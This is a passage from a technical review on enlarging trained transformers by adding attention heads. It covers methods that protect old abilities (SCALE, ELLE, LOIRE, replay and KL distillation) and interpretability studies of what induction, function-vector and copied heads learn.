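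Vectors are columns, so the matrix multiplies from the left. W is the old matrix, X and Y are the old parts of the input and output, and X^up and Y^up are the new parts. For the query, key and value matrices, Y^up contains the queries, keys and values of the new heads. In the output projection, the new heads affect the old entries of the residual stream only through the block W^12.

If W^12 starts at zero and is frozen, Y remains WX whatever the other blocks learn. The new heads can read everything in the old stream, but the old heads receive nothing from the new ones.

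For example, let W, X and X^up be single numbers, with W = 2, X = 3 and X^up = 5. The old output is 2 × 3 = 6. If W^21 and W^22 both start at 1, the new output is 8. Training could move them to -1 and 4, which would change the new output to 17 and leave the old one at 6. If W^12 were trainable and moved from 0 to 0.1, the old output would become 6.5, and every later layer would receive a different input. In the ordinary head-addition recipe, the rows that start at zero are trainable, and they add the new head's output directly to the old stream.

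#### A gap in the guarantee

The proof in SCALE covers a simplified network with residual connections but no attention, feed-forward layers or normalisation. Normalisation matters because it divides the old entries by an average that new entries change. If the old entries are (3, 4), a new entry of 5 raises the average square from 12.5 to 16.7. This change depends on the text, so a constant correction cannot fix it, as it could if the new entries were all zeros.

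Yuan, Huang and colleagues had already solved this for a model with the same one-way structure in *Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens* (2024). They calculate the average from the old entries only, which requires changing one line of the code that runs the model.

Even a perfectly preserved old stream doesn't keep the model's answers the same. SCALE adds the new part's scores for each possible next token to the old ones:

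$$Z=W_{\mathrm{out}}X_L+W_{\mathrm{out}}^{\mathrm{up}}X_L^{\mathrm{up}}$$

where L marks the last layer. Suppose the old part gives "cat" a score of 4.0 and "dog" 3.5. If the new part adds -0.2 and 0.6, the totals are 3.8 and 4.1, and the model now prefers "dog". Lee and colleagues define preservation as the ability to recover the old function from part of the enlarged one. That is a real property, but users see the combined scores.

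An expanded model can preserve its old answers exactly. Yuan and colleagues read the model's ordinary output from the old entries alone and use the new entries to predict how people would rate the response. *Fine-tuning Image Transformers using Learnable Memory* (2022) does the equivalent in image recognition, using an attention mask that stops the old tokens from attending to the new ones, so the original classification stays identical. In both models, however, the old output can't benefit from anything the new parts learn.

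The new parts can still learn a good deal. When Yuan and colleagues used the predicted ratings to guide a 7-billion-weight Llama model, its responses earned an average reward of 4.92, up from 3.98 without guidance. Guidance from a separate full-size rating model raised the reward to 5.03. Guidance from a new output layer, trained alone on the frozen network, raised it only to 4.22, so the added heads and feed-forward units extracted information that a simple output layer could not. The experiment didn't measure the heads' contribution separately.

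#### Learning Korean, keeping English

Lee and colleagues tested SCALE on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B with 60 billion tokens of Korean web text. They left out English because it would have refreshed the old material. SCALE widened the residual stream by 256 entries, equivalent to four heads of 64 entries each, and the feed-forward layers by 1,024 units.

The SCALE paper compares three versions of its method. SCALE-Preserve keeps W^12 at zero in every layer. SCALE-Adapt trains it in all but the lowest three layers. SCALE-Route calculates the old part's scores with and without W^12. If the two sets of scores are similar enough, it averages them and adds the new part's scores from SCALE-Preserve. Otherwise it uses SCALE-Adapt's scores.

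| Method | Learning rate | English average | Korean average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 47.14 | 51.15 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 42.79 | 57.21 |
| LoRA (low-rank corrections) | 0.00001 | 42.59 | 57.25 |
| Freezing the bottom three layers | 0.00001 | 42.44 | 54.67 |
| LLaMA Pro (added layers) | 0.0002 | 44.55 | 55.81 |
| SCALE-Preserve | 0.001 | 46.09 | 53.14 |
| SCALE-Adapt | 0.001 | 46.15 | 55.09 |
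| SCALE-Route | 0.001 | 46.49 | 55.50 |

SCALE-Route lost 0.65 points in English and gained 4.35 in Korean, while full fine-tuning lost 4.35 and gained 6.06. SCALE-Route therefore achieved about 70% of full fine-tuning's Korean gain with 15% of its English loss, a good tradeoff for many purposes. SCALE-Preserve lost about a point of English even with W^12 at zero throughout, and it learned the least Korean.

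Lee and colleagues chose the learning rates so that every method would learn Korean about equally well, which would let them compare forgetting fairly. Perplexity on Korean text ended up almost the same for every method except SCALE-Preserve. The Korean test scores are less informative because they average only three tests, and on one of these, a set of yes-or-no questions, every trained model scored between 50 and 53, close to guessing.

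The English result is more convincing, partly because it is so uneven across tests. Full fine-tuning lowered the MMLU score from 36.8 to 26.0, close to the 25 expected from guessing, while SCALE-Route kept it at 36.3. MMLU accounts for about half of full fine-tuning's average drop in score.

Which layers may write to the old stream also matters. Lee and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the output can shift:

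$$(L-p)\,\epsilon\,(1+a)^{L-p-1}\,(1+b)^{p}\,\lVert X_0\rVert$$

Here L is the number of layers, the lowest p of which keep W^12 at zero, and X_0 is the input to the first layer. ε is the limit on the size of a layer's update, a is the limit on the size of the weights in layers that can write to the old stream, and b is the smaller limit for the preserving layers. A change in a low layer passes through many others, so opening the lower layers raises the limit fastest. The formula is useful for deciding where to allow changes, but it isn't a guarantee, because it gives zero when every layer preserves the old stream, and SCALE-Preserve meets that condition but still lost English.

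Starting values also affected learning. The new parts learned Korean best when W^21, through which they read the old stream, started as a compressed version of the old matrix and W^22 started at zero. Random starting values gave worse results. This modestly supports basing new heads' starting values on old weights.

#### The biography test

Lee and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with 200,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They taught Pythia-160M, a small open model, about the first 100,000 and trained it to answer questions about 50,000 of them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people and tracked its accuracy on the earlier questions.

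With full fine-tuning and with LLaMA Pro, accuracy on the old questions fell to about 15% within 200 steps. SCALE-Route stayed at 100% for the first 4,000 steps and then declined to 36.9% by the end, even though W^12 was trainable in only one of the 12 layers. A test that stopped at step 4,000 would have shown no forgetting with SCALE-Route.

One weakness of the routing rule is that it falls back on the adapted version whenever the two sets of scores disagree. They may disagree because the text is new and the adapted scores are better, but also because training has damaged the model's handling of old text, in which case the rule selects the damaged version. A router that detected old text would protect the model's handling of it better, but it would have to detect it correctly every time.

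### Growing while rereading old text

Many developers who enlarge a model for new material train all the weights and mix in old text to limit forgetting. In *ELLE*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained small models on five kinds of text in turn: Wikipedia and books, news, Amazon reviews, biomedical papers and computer science papers. Before each new kind, they made the model wider and deeper by copying weights and adding a little noise. They then trained it for 5,000 steps on stored samples of old text to repair the damage from the enlargement. When they moved on to the new text, they kept one tenth of each batch as old text.

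The table gives the final results for a BERT-style model that grew from 30 to 125 million weights. The right-hand column gives the average rise in perplexity on the four earlier kinds of text since the model finished learning each. All methods had the same training time.

| Method | Average perplexity | Average rise on earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training only | 9.93 | 9.81 |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 9.94 | 9.82 |
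| Replay of old text | 6.39 | 3.16 |
| Distillation on old text | 6.92 | 1.92 |
| Frozen network with new branches | 4.76 | 0.00 |
| ELLE | 4.06 | 0.44 |

Distillation trains a model to reproduce the probabilities of an earlier version of itself. Here it prevented more forgetting than replay but left the model slightly worse overall. The frozen network forgot nothing because its old branches did not change, but such a system needs a way to select the right branch for each text.

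Growth contributed a lot to ELLE's result. With replay but no growth, the average rise was 3.16. Adding only width and the repair phase reduced it to 0.89, and adding only depth reduced it to 0.94. Width here includes the residual stream and the feed-forward layers as well as attention heads.

#### LOIRE and its puzzling head stage

Han and colleagues used the same five kinds of text for LOIRE, but enlarged one dimension at a time: the residual stream, then the feed-forward layers, the heads and finally the number of layers. A GPT-style model grew from 27.6 to 104.8 million weights. After each enlargement, they warmed the model up on old text, with distillation from all of its earlier versions, not only the latest.

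LOIRE ended with an average perplexity of 19.19, and its perplexity on earlier text fell by an average of 3.84, so the model had become better at the old material. ELLE ended at 21.75, and its perplexity on earlier text rose by an average of 3.13. A model that had the full final size from the start and also reread old text ended at 20.66, with an average rise of 8.58. On ten classification tasks, LOIRE averaged 84.8%, ELLE 83.4%, and the full-size model 83.2%.

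Most of the protection against forgetting came from distillation. Without it, LOIRE ended with a perplexity of 22.85 and a forgetting score of +5.35, so growth with replay alone predicted text worse than the full-size model with replay, although it forgot less. Distillation from a single predecessor gave 22.19 and +4.86, and reversing the order of the growth stages gave 22.23 and -2.05. Han and colleagues didn't give the full-size model the same distillation, so their comparison doesn't show how much the growth itself helped.

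LOIRE's reported model sizes cast doubt on what would otherwise be the best evidence on added heads, a stage that changes only their number, from 6 to 12 per layer. The paper reports 71.69 million weights both before and after that stage, but six more heads per layer with the existing dimension of 128 would have added about 14 million.

The sizes fit a different operation, in which six heads of dimension 128 become twelve of dimension 64. Yao and colleagues note that earlier growth methods commonly set the head dimension to the model's width divided by the number of heads, and Han and colleagues say that the number of heads doesn't affect the model's size. But this operation would conflict with Han and colleagues' description, in which the old heads keep their weights and the new ones start with their output rows set to zero.

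Splitting a head also changes the output. Suppose the first half of a head's query and key vectors gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0, and the second half gives them 0 and 2. The whole head adds these to get 2 and 2, so it attends to both tokens equally. Leaving aside the usual scaling, the first of two separate heads would give the tokens weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the second would give them 0.12 and 0.88. In LOIRE's BERT-style version, perplexity rose from 4.98 to 5.18 when the number of heads changed, whereas preserving the output exactly would have left it unchanged.

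The head stage doesn't look especially successful either. Average perplexity fell from 29.18 to 24.63, but the second average includes biomedical papers, which had just been added to the training data and had a perplexity of only 13.45. Over the three earlier kinds of text, the average rose from 29.18 to about 30.1. In a version that grew to 1.1 billion weights, the average rise in perplexity on earlier text increased from 32.62 to 36.97 at this stage.

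That larger model recovered to 3.49 when it gained layers and trained on computer science papers. A fixed-size model also recovered at that point, from 57.38 to 19.52, so part of the improvement probably came from the text itself.

### What replay and distillation can protect

Freezing keeps weights unchanged, and SCALE's zero block keeps part of the internal state unchanged. Replay and distillation act directly on the model's predictions, which are closer to what a developer wants to preserve. However, they protect the model's earlier behavior only to the extent that the old text in the training mix represents it.

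The developer of a downloaded model often doesn't have that text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that text generated by the model itself can take its place. They froze a copy of the model, sampled text from it, and added a second term to the training loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}}=L_{\mathrm{new}}+\lambda L_{\mathrm{replay}}$$

The number λ sets how strongly training resists change. The replay term can be either the ordinary next-token loss on the sampled text or the KL divergence, which compares the two models' full sets of probabilities.

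Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the retrained model gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the next token in the sampled text is the first of these, the next-token loss is the same for both models. The KL divergence is 0.3 × ln 3 - 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.22, so it reflects the change without more samples. The two losses agree on average over many samples, but the KL loss is less noisy.

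Marek and colleagues used this on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B while teaching it Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The KL term almost eliminated forgetting on three knowledge and reasoning tests, whether the replayed text came from the model itself or from another model's training data. Training on that other model's data with the ordinary next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had a second new body of text to learn.

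*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results from experiments on Qwen models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Replaying real data reduced the losses on earlier tasks but did not eliminate them. Average accuracy could also hide forgetting, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Average perplexity hides forgetting in the same way in LOIRE's head stage.

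Distillation suits added heads particularly well if the old weights are frozen, because switching the new heads off gives the original model's predictions and the developer doesn't need to store a second copy of the network. The KL term penalises the new heads for changing predictions on old text, which freezing alone doesn't do.

#### Does spare capacity help?

Marek and colleagues found that capacity affects forgetting when training penalizes changes to old predictions, though Lok's result might suggest it has little effect. They trained two models with 6 million weights on different amounts of text, then taught both Spanish, using a KL term as the penalty. The model that had seen 20 tokens per weight learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The one that had seen 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

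These findings are compatible. Extra capacity doesn't protect old abilities by itself, as Lok's enlarged model shows, but replay may need spare capacity to work well. Meta's small model was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, about 7,300 per weight, which makes it a plausible candidate for extra heads. It still learned Verilog with almost no forgetting and no added weights, so a modest amount of new material may not require extra heads. Marek and colleagues compared models built at different sizes and did not enlarge a trained one.

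In Lok's experiments, training all the weights with some old text mixed in (replay) raised Wikipedia perplexity to between 125 and 127, which was worse than freezing the old weights and using no old text. Lok set up that run as an example of destructive training and did not try other mixing ratios. The result shows that replay can fail, but it is weak evidence about how replay usually performs.

### Heads on their own

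None of these experiments adds only attention heads, and published tests that do are hard to find. The nearest is a comparison within SCALE. Lee and colleagues kept W^12 at zero in the lower half of the layers and made it trainable in the upper half, for either the attention matrices or the feed-forward matrices. English perplexity ended only slightly above the original model's 10.4 when W^12 was trainable in the attention matrices, but much higher when it was trainable in the feed-forward matrices.

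This is mildly encouraging for added heads, but both versions contained the same new heads and feed-forward units and differed only in which of them could write to the old stream. The feed-forward block also has far more weights, which Lee and colleagues give as the likely reason for the difference. A fair comparison of forgetting also requires evidence that both versions learned equally well, because a part that learns nothing would cause no forgetting.

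A clean test would compare four versions of Meta's small model, all with the same depth and residual stream width. The first would gain a complete head in every layer, which adds 524,288 weights per layer. The second would gain the same number of weights as feed-forward units, or about 85 units per layer, because each unit has three sets of 2,048 weights. The third would train a LoRA correction of the same size, and the fourth would train the original weights with nothing added.

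The researchers would train each version on the same new text, with its own tuned learning rate and several random seeds, both with and without a KL term on old text. They would then compare perplexity on each kind of old text once the versions had learned the new text equally well. To find out whether the new knowledge was in the new heads or the rest of the network, they would repeat the runs with the old weights unfrozen and then switch off the new heads.

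## What attention heads specialise in, and what copied or added heads become

The simplest way to find out whether an added head has learned anything is to switch it off and see what gets worse. Researchers study the heads that form in ordinary training the same way, and some have functions simple enough to describe in a sentence. This research can also help decide whether to add heads at all, because a model with idle or adaptable heads may be able to learn new material without extra ones.

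### How researchers establish what a head does

A head's attention weights show which earlier tokens it reads. They can suggest the head's role, but they don't show what it copies from those tokens or whether later layers use that information. For example, a newly added head whose output rows are all zero contributes nothing, even if it attends to the right word.

Ablation tests whether the model depends on the head. The researcher replaces the head's result with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measures how much performance falls. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) sets the result to zero just before the output projection, which leaves the attention weights in that layer unchanged. An average is usually safer, because zeros can give later layers inputs unlike any that occurred in training. Removing almost any head may do some harm, so a good experiment also removes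 the same number of random heads for comparison, preferably from the same layers.

Activation patching tests what information an attention head's output contains. A researcher saves the head's output on one text and substitutes it for the head's output on another. If the model's answer changes to fit the first text, the saved output contained the relevant information.

Ablating heads one at a time can mislead when several heads do the same work. Suppose a feed-forward unit switches on when its input exceeds 1, and two heads each supply 1.5. Removing either head leaves 1.5, so the unit stays on and each head looks useless. Removing both switches it off. Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), suggest that something like this happens in real models. They found that a model's ability to use its context depends on which combination of heads they removed, and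 that the heads' separate contributions don't simply add up.

The results also depend on the measurement used. In the same study, removing most other kinds of head seemed to improve learning from context. The score measured how much better the model predicted tokens late in a text than early ones. When removing heads made ordinary prediction worse, context could help more, so the score rose even though the model had become worse overall.

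### Four kinds of head

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Take the text "Marta Kowal opened the door. Marta", and treat each word as one token. At the second "Marta", the head attends mostly to "Kowal", the token that followed the first "Marta", and copies it, which raises the score for "Kowal" as the next token.

This takes two heads in different layers. The vector for "Kowal" at first contains nothing about the word before it. A head in a lower layer reads the previous token at each position, and at "Kowal" it adds a record of "Marta" to the residual stream. The induction head's key at "Kowal" includes that record, and its query at the second "Marta" matches it. If the attention weight is 0.9, nine tenths of the head's result comes from the value vector of "Kowal". The output projection turns that vector into support for predicting "Kowal" next.

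Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, score this behaviour by giving the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row. A head's induction score is the average attention it gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. Because the tokens are random, the model can't use meaning to find the right position.

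A function-vector head computes a summary of a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", its output at the last position helps the model answer "small". Yin and Steinhardt measure this effect by patching. They shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, then replace one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task. If the replacement raises the probability of "small" from 0.05 to 0.20, the head's function-vector score on that prompt is 0.15.

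Successor heads read a token that belongs to an ordered sequence, such as "Monday", and raise the model's score for the next one, "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) identified them from their weights, without looking at attention patterns. They passed the vector for each token through the head's value and output matrices and checked whether the correct successor got a higher score than every other member of the sequence. A head qualified if it succeeded for more than half of a set of numbers, days, months and letters. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion weights.

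Gould and colleagues tested the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of ordinary text, and succession accounted for only about 38% of the loss reduction in the cases where the head helped. The head also helped the model form acronyms, such as the one for "Medical Research Council Technology". A name like "successor head" therefore describes the behaviour that researchers looked for, which may not be all the head does.

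Retrieval heads find a passage relevant to the question in a long prompt and copy its tokens into the answer. Like induction heads, they copy tokens, but the question doesn't have to repeat the words just before the passage.

### Which heads carry learning from examples

For some time, induction heads were the leading explanation of few-shot learning, the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and one new question. They scored the heads on one set of tasks and tested the effect of ablating them on 19 others.

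The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no head in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the rest. The scores were still related, since in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing heads with high induction scores therefore also removes some function-vector heads, which carry task summaries.

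Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads by removing the heads that scored highest as one kind, except those in the top 2% for the other. Removing function-vector heads still substantially reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally, which helps explain why earlier studies of small models concluded that induction heads played the main role.

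The earlier studies also used the score that compares late tokens with early ones. By that score, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than about 345 million weights. Both kinds of head help a model use its context, so whether an added head looks important depends on what the developer measures.

A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, which have published checkpoints from throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism, although some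 function-vector heads never had a high induction score. A developer who labels an added head after training it for a thousand steps may be describing a role that would change with more training.

Head dimension may matter too. The highest function-vector scores were in two Pythia models with head dimensions of 128 and 256, while most other models of similar size used 64 or 80. Yin and Steinhardt call this evidence preliminary, since the models also differ in other ways. If head dimension does matter, one wide new head might learn a task summary better than several narrow ones with the same total number of weights.

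### Spare heads and shared work

In 2019, Voita and colleagues and Michel and colleagues independently showed that trained models can perform almost as well with many of their heads removed. These results made a layer with 12 or 16 heads look wasteful. They are still the most obvious argument against adding heads, because a model that barely uses the heads it has may not need more.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because whether a head is removable depends on the test. Removing ten random heads from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, lowered accuracy by one point on an easy version of a puzzle and by eight points on a harder one. A translation benchmark or a test of everyday questions might have missed the second effect. A head may also be removable only because another head can take its place, as in the feed-forward unit example, and such a head isn't free for new work.

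Some heads seem to be idle for part of training. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) followed heads through training and found that they often moved from inactive to specialised and back. The number of specialised heads still grew, because new ones appeared faster than old ones changed role. General-purpose roles came first and were more stable.

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, show why a redundant head can do harm. Softmax weights must add up to one, so when nothing in the text is relevant to a head, it still outputs an average of irrelevant input. In their mathematical model, where the layer's output is the plain average of its heads, this adds noise to every prediction. Scaling down a head's output helps only partly, because the same scaling applies to texts where the head is useful. They get the best possible predictions by changing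 the normalisation so that a head can contribute almost nothing when nothing is relevant to it.

A standard added head has the same limitation. Training can make its output rows larger or smaller, but the head can't switch off for texts where its output doesn't help. It can learn to achieve a similar effect by attending to a token whose value vector is close to zero, but only if the training data include texts on which its output does harm.

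### Does new material need new heads?

A model may be able to learn about a new subject using the attention heads it already has. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) studies continual pre-training, which is further next-token training on a large new body of text. It describes three kinds of head that help a model recall facts. In a sentence such as "The capital of Peru is", a mover head reads from the subject, "Peru", and extracts its attributes. A relation head reads from "capital", and a mixture head does both. If training adds facts about a new country to what the model computes at the country's name, the existing mover heads may be able to extract them unchanged.

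*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) looks for heads that are active in a model after training for reasoning but not in the baseline model. It calls them "emergent" and tests their importance by setting the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero. These heads already existed in the baseline model but were not involved in the task.

Heads can also take on new work without any change to their weights, as the translation experiment by Adila and colleagues hinted. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (Jin, Deng and Wang, 2026) provides much more detail.

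#### Frozen heads that learn to read further back

The puzzle is a short program. One line sets Q to "lemon", a later line sets T to Q, another sets W to T, and the program then prints W. The model has to answer "lemon" without writing out intermediate steps. The program also contains a second, unrelated chain of assignments, which the model has to ignore. Qwen3-8B solved only 15.5% of programs with chains of 24 lines.

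Jin and colleagues froze the whole model and added a LoRA, a small trainable correction, at the input of layer 14. It changes the residual stream h at every position to

$$h \leftarrow s\,h + BAh$$

The matrix A compresses the vector of 4,096 numbers to eight, B expands it back to 4,096, and s is a single scaling factor that stayed within 1% of 1. The correction has 65,537 weights, about an eighth as many as one complete head in one layer of Meta's small model. After training, Qwen3-8B solved 99% of the 24-line programs.

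The correction processes each position separately, so only the frozen attention heads can move information from one line to another. Jin and colleagues measured how far up its own chain each line attended, compared with the other chain. Without the correction, only attention to the parent line, the one that defines the variable being copied, clearly favoured the right chain. With the correction, heads attended two lines up in layers 16 to 18, and three, four, six and seven lines up in layers 19 to 22. Each line used results already computed at earlier lines, so information about which chain a line belonged to could spread quickly down the program.

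To check that these heads mattered, Jin and colleagues removed them from the corrected model and tested it on programs with interleaved chains.

| Heads removed | 8 lines | 12 lines | 16 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 87% | 89% |
| Ten heads that read the parent line | 55% | 46% | 53% |
| Ten random heads from the same layers | 94% | 79% | 83% |
| Eight heads that read further up | 79% | 68% | 65% |
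| Eight random heads from the same layers | 95% | 87% | 90% |

Training used two chains, so guessing between them would give 50%. Removing the ten parent-reading heads therefore eliminated almost all of the ability. The eight longer-reading heads also mattered, though less. The random controls show that removing just any ten heads would not have had the same effect.

The experiment on a second model, Ouro-1.4B, is better evidence that individual heads changed their behaviour. This model runs the same layers several times for each token. Most of the heads that read furthest with the correction had read no further than the parent line without it. One head in layer 12 began spreading its attention over six lines of the chain. When Jin and colleagues removed the seven heads that read furthest, the model could follow chains of only 12 lines after four passes. When they removed seven random heads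 instead, it could follow a median of 24 lines over 20 draws.

During pre-training, the model had already developed much of what the correction used. Jin and colleagues trained the same kind of correction on checkpoints of OLMo, another open model. With the correction, a checkpoint taken after 84 billion tokens of pre-training could follow about 10 lines, and one taken after 336 billion tokens could follow about 24. Without it, each could follow fewer than two.

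These results are a strong reason to try redirecting existing heads before adding new ones, at least when the new skill extends something the model already does. Qwen3-8B already had heads that read the parent line, and the correction made them part of a longer computation. The experiment didn't test a skill for which no existing head has a useful starting pattern. It also tested reasoning about text in the prompt, so it is weak evidence about storing a large body of new facts.

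### What copied heads become

The best evidence on what copied heads become comes from Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They trained a model that began with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating its four middle layers. The copies started with the originals' weights and optimiser averages, then trained independently. For comparison, they trained a standard model with 36 layers from the start and about 3 billion weights, and a looped model that applied a block of eight layers twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

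A copied layer is at a different depth from the original, so it receives different inputs and gradients. The symmetry that keeps copies within one layer identical therefore doesn't arise.

#### Four ancestors for twelve heads

Each layer has 16 heads, so the finished model has 576. Kapl and colleagues took the twelve with the highest induction scores, the top 2%, and traced each one back through the duplications. The twelve descended from four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten came from two ancestors in the same layer, and both of these already had high induction scores before the first duplication. The other two ancestors had low scores at first, and their descendants became induction heads later.

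The growth rule gives every original head nine descendants, counting the original itself, so the two early induction heads had 18 descendants among the 576 heads. Ten of the top twelve came from those two, compared with about 0.4 (12 × 18/576) expected if ancestry made no difference. The pattern was also visible in the finished model, where strong induction heads occupied the same position in layers four, eight or more apart. The standard model had no such repetition.

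Copied heads had plenty of time to change. In the published schedule, the first duplication came after about 2,800 of 42,400 training steps, and about 13,000 steps, or 31 billion tokens, remained after the last. An early role can evidently survive a long period of independent training, though it doesn't always stay equally strong. Eight of the 18 descendants were outside the top twelve, including one of the two original heads, although three of its copies made it.

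Function-vector heads showed weaker inheritance. The top twelve descended from eight ancestors, and two of those ancestors accounted for six of the twelve. Function-vector heads form later in training, so fewer of them had fully formed when the copying began. If that explains the weaker inheritance, a head copied from a fully trained model would be more likely to inherit a function-vector role. Kapl and colleagues didn't test this.

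Duplicating a whole layer changes the model's output, which also caused some disruption. Induction and function-vector scores both dropped after the early growth steps, then recovered. At the end of training, the grown model had higher induction scores than the standard one but lower function-vector scores.

#### How much the copied heads matter

Kapl and colleagues then removed between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average, following Yin and Steinhardt. When they removed induction heads, they kept the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, which agrees with the earlier study. But when they removed a larger share of heads, removing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the standard one, both in few-shot performance and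 in the gain from early to late tokens.

With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off early in the text, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. Late in the text, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but function-vector heads mattered more throughout the text in the standard model.

The grown model therefore used its inherited induction heads, so they weren't just surplus copies. The ablations don't show whether it relied on them because they were copies. A model with a larger number of strong induction heads might rely on them just as much, however it got them.

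#### Learning from context

The grown model predicted the first tokens of a text worse than the standard model, matched it around position 1,000, and did better after that. It scored about seven percentage points higher on school mathematics problems when given eight solved examples. Training it took about a quarter less computation. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge, with 39.3% on MMLU for the grown model and 39.2% for the standard one. The grown model's advantage seems to come mainly from better use of the prompt.

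Two sets of smaller experiments gave similar results. In the first, 12-layer models predicted strings from artificial languages that did not occur in training, and the grown and looped models were more accurate than the standard one. In the second, models labelled images of handwritten characters, which they could do either by comparing an image with labelled examples in the prompt or by memorising which label belonged to which character. The grown and looped models kept more of the ability to use the examples than the standard 12-layer model, but they memorised less.

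When the labels changed in every sequence, so that memorising them didn't help, the grown and looped models learned to use the examples sooner than the standard 12-layer model. By the end of training, all the models scored close to 100%.

The character experiment also suggests an explanation that has little to do with copied heads. The grown model behaved much like the four-layer model it started from. Starting with a shallow network may favour learning from context, and growth may then preserve that tendency. Each language model was also trained only once, so some of the smaller differences could be ordinary variation between runs. The ancestry result is less fragile, because there were ten descendants where chance predicts fewer than one.

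The main lesson for someone adding heads to a finished model is that a copy of a strong head can keep its role. However, the conditions favoured this result, because each head was copied with its whole layer, including the other heads and the feed-forward part, and training continued on the same broad mixture of text. A single head copied within its own layer and then trained on specialised material has less support for its old role, and the training does less to preserve that role.

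### Heads that start from random weights

There seems to be no comparable study of randomly initialised heads added to a trained model. Such a study would record whether the new heads become induction heads, duplicate existing ones, take on roles of their own or stay idle. For now, the closest thing to a prediction comes from mathematical models of how heads specialise in different tasks when they all start training together.

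*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) describes a one-layer transformer with three heads, trained on artificial sequences in which the next token depended on three groups of earlier positions, each less important than the one before. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. While a head was moving, the other heads' outputs changed to cancel its unwanted effects. When the heads started out identical, they learned to attend only to the most important group.

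The same mathematics suggests what would happen to a head added later. In Yüksel and colleagues' simplified version, every head learns from the gap between the correct output and the current prediction. Suppose three positions matter, with strengths 4, 2 and 1, and frozen old heads account for the first one exactly. The gap then contains only the second and third patterns for a new head to learn from.

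Let the new head start with zero values and equal attention to all three positions. (In this simplified model, the value matrix also does the work of the output projection.) On the first step, its values grow toward a mixture with twice as much of the second pattern as of the third. The push on its attention scores is proportional to those values times the remaining strengths:

$$(0,\;2\times 2,\;1\times 1)=(0,\,4,\,1)$$

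Attention weights must add up to one, so only differences from the average affect them. The average is 5/3 and the differences are about -1.7, 2.3 and -0.7, so attention rises at the second position and falls at the other two. The new head therefore learns the strongest pattern that the old heads have missed.

In a real model, new material may contain patterns that the old heads don't cover, and training would push an added head to learn the most useful of these first. If the old heads are also trainable, one that is already close to the right pattern may learn it before the new head does. That would fit the finding that small corrections can give existing heads new functions. Freezing the old heads prevents this, though several new heads could still compete with one another.

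The theory also predicts that heads take time to specialise. In simulations by Sagitova and colleagues with vectors of 10,000 numbers, heads began to learn their shared signal after about one unit of training time and started to specialise only after about ten. A developer who checks several new heads early may find them all doing the same thing.

The amount of new text also limits how heads specialise. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERT models on datasets of different sizes. Heads that link words according to grammar appeared fairly suddenly once the dataset was large enough. In their mathematical model, this change is a true phase transition, and heads learn stronger features before weaker ones as the data grows. With too little data and weak regularisation, the heads still differed from one another, but only because each had fitted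 chance patterns in the sample. Yüksel and colleagues likewise found that their transformer learned fewer patterns from smaller datasets.

A new head with a distinctive attention pattern may therefore have learned nothing of general use. Researchers can test this by removing the head and measuring whether the model gets worse at predicting text it was not trained on.

These theories describe networks with a single attention layer whose heads all begin untrained. A new head could learn more easily in a trained model, because lower layers already supply useful information. A new induction head, for example, could use the records of previous tokens that an existing head writes, and learn only its own half of the mechanism. A new head could equally find learning harder, because other heads already do the most valuable work and what remains may be too weak or scattered for one head to learn.

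A small experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could add one copied head and one random head to each layer of a small open model, freeze the rest, and train several runs with different random seeds. At each checkpoint, they would record the new heads' induction and function-vector scores and compare their attention with that of every old head. They would also remove the new heads one at a time and in groups, on both old and new text, because if two new heads learned the same thing, removing only one could have little effect.

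## How added heads compare with other ways of enlarging a trained model

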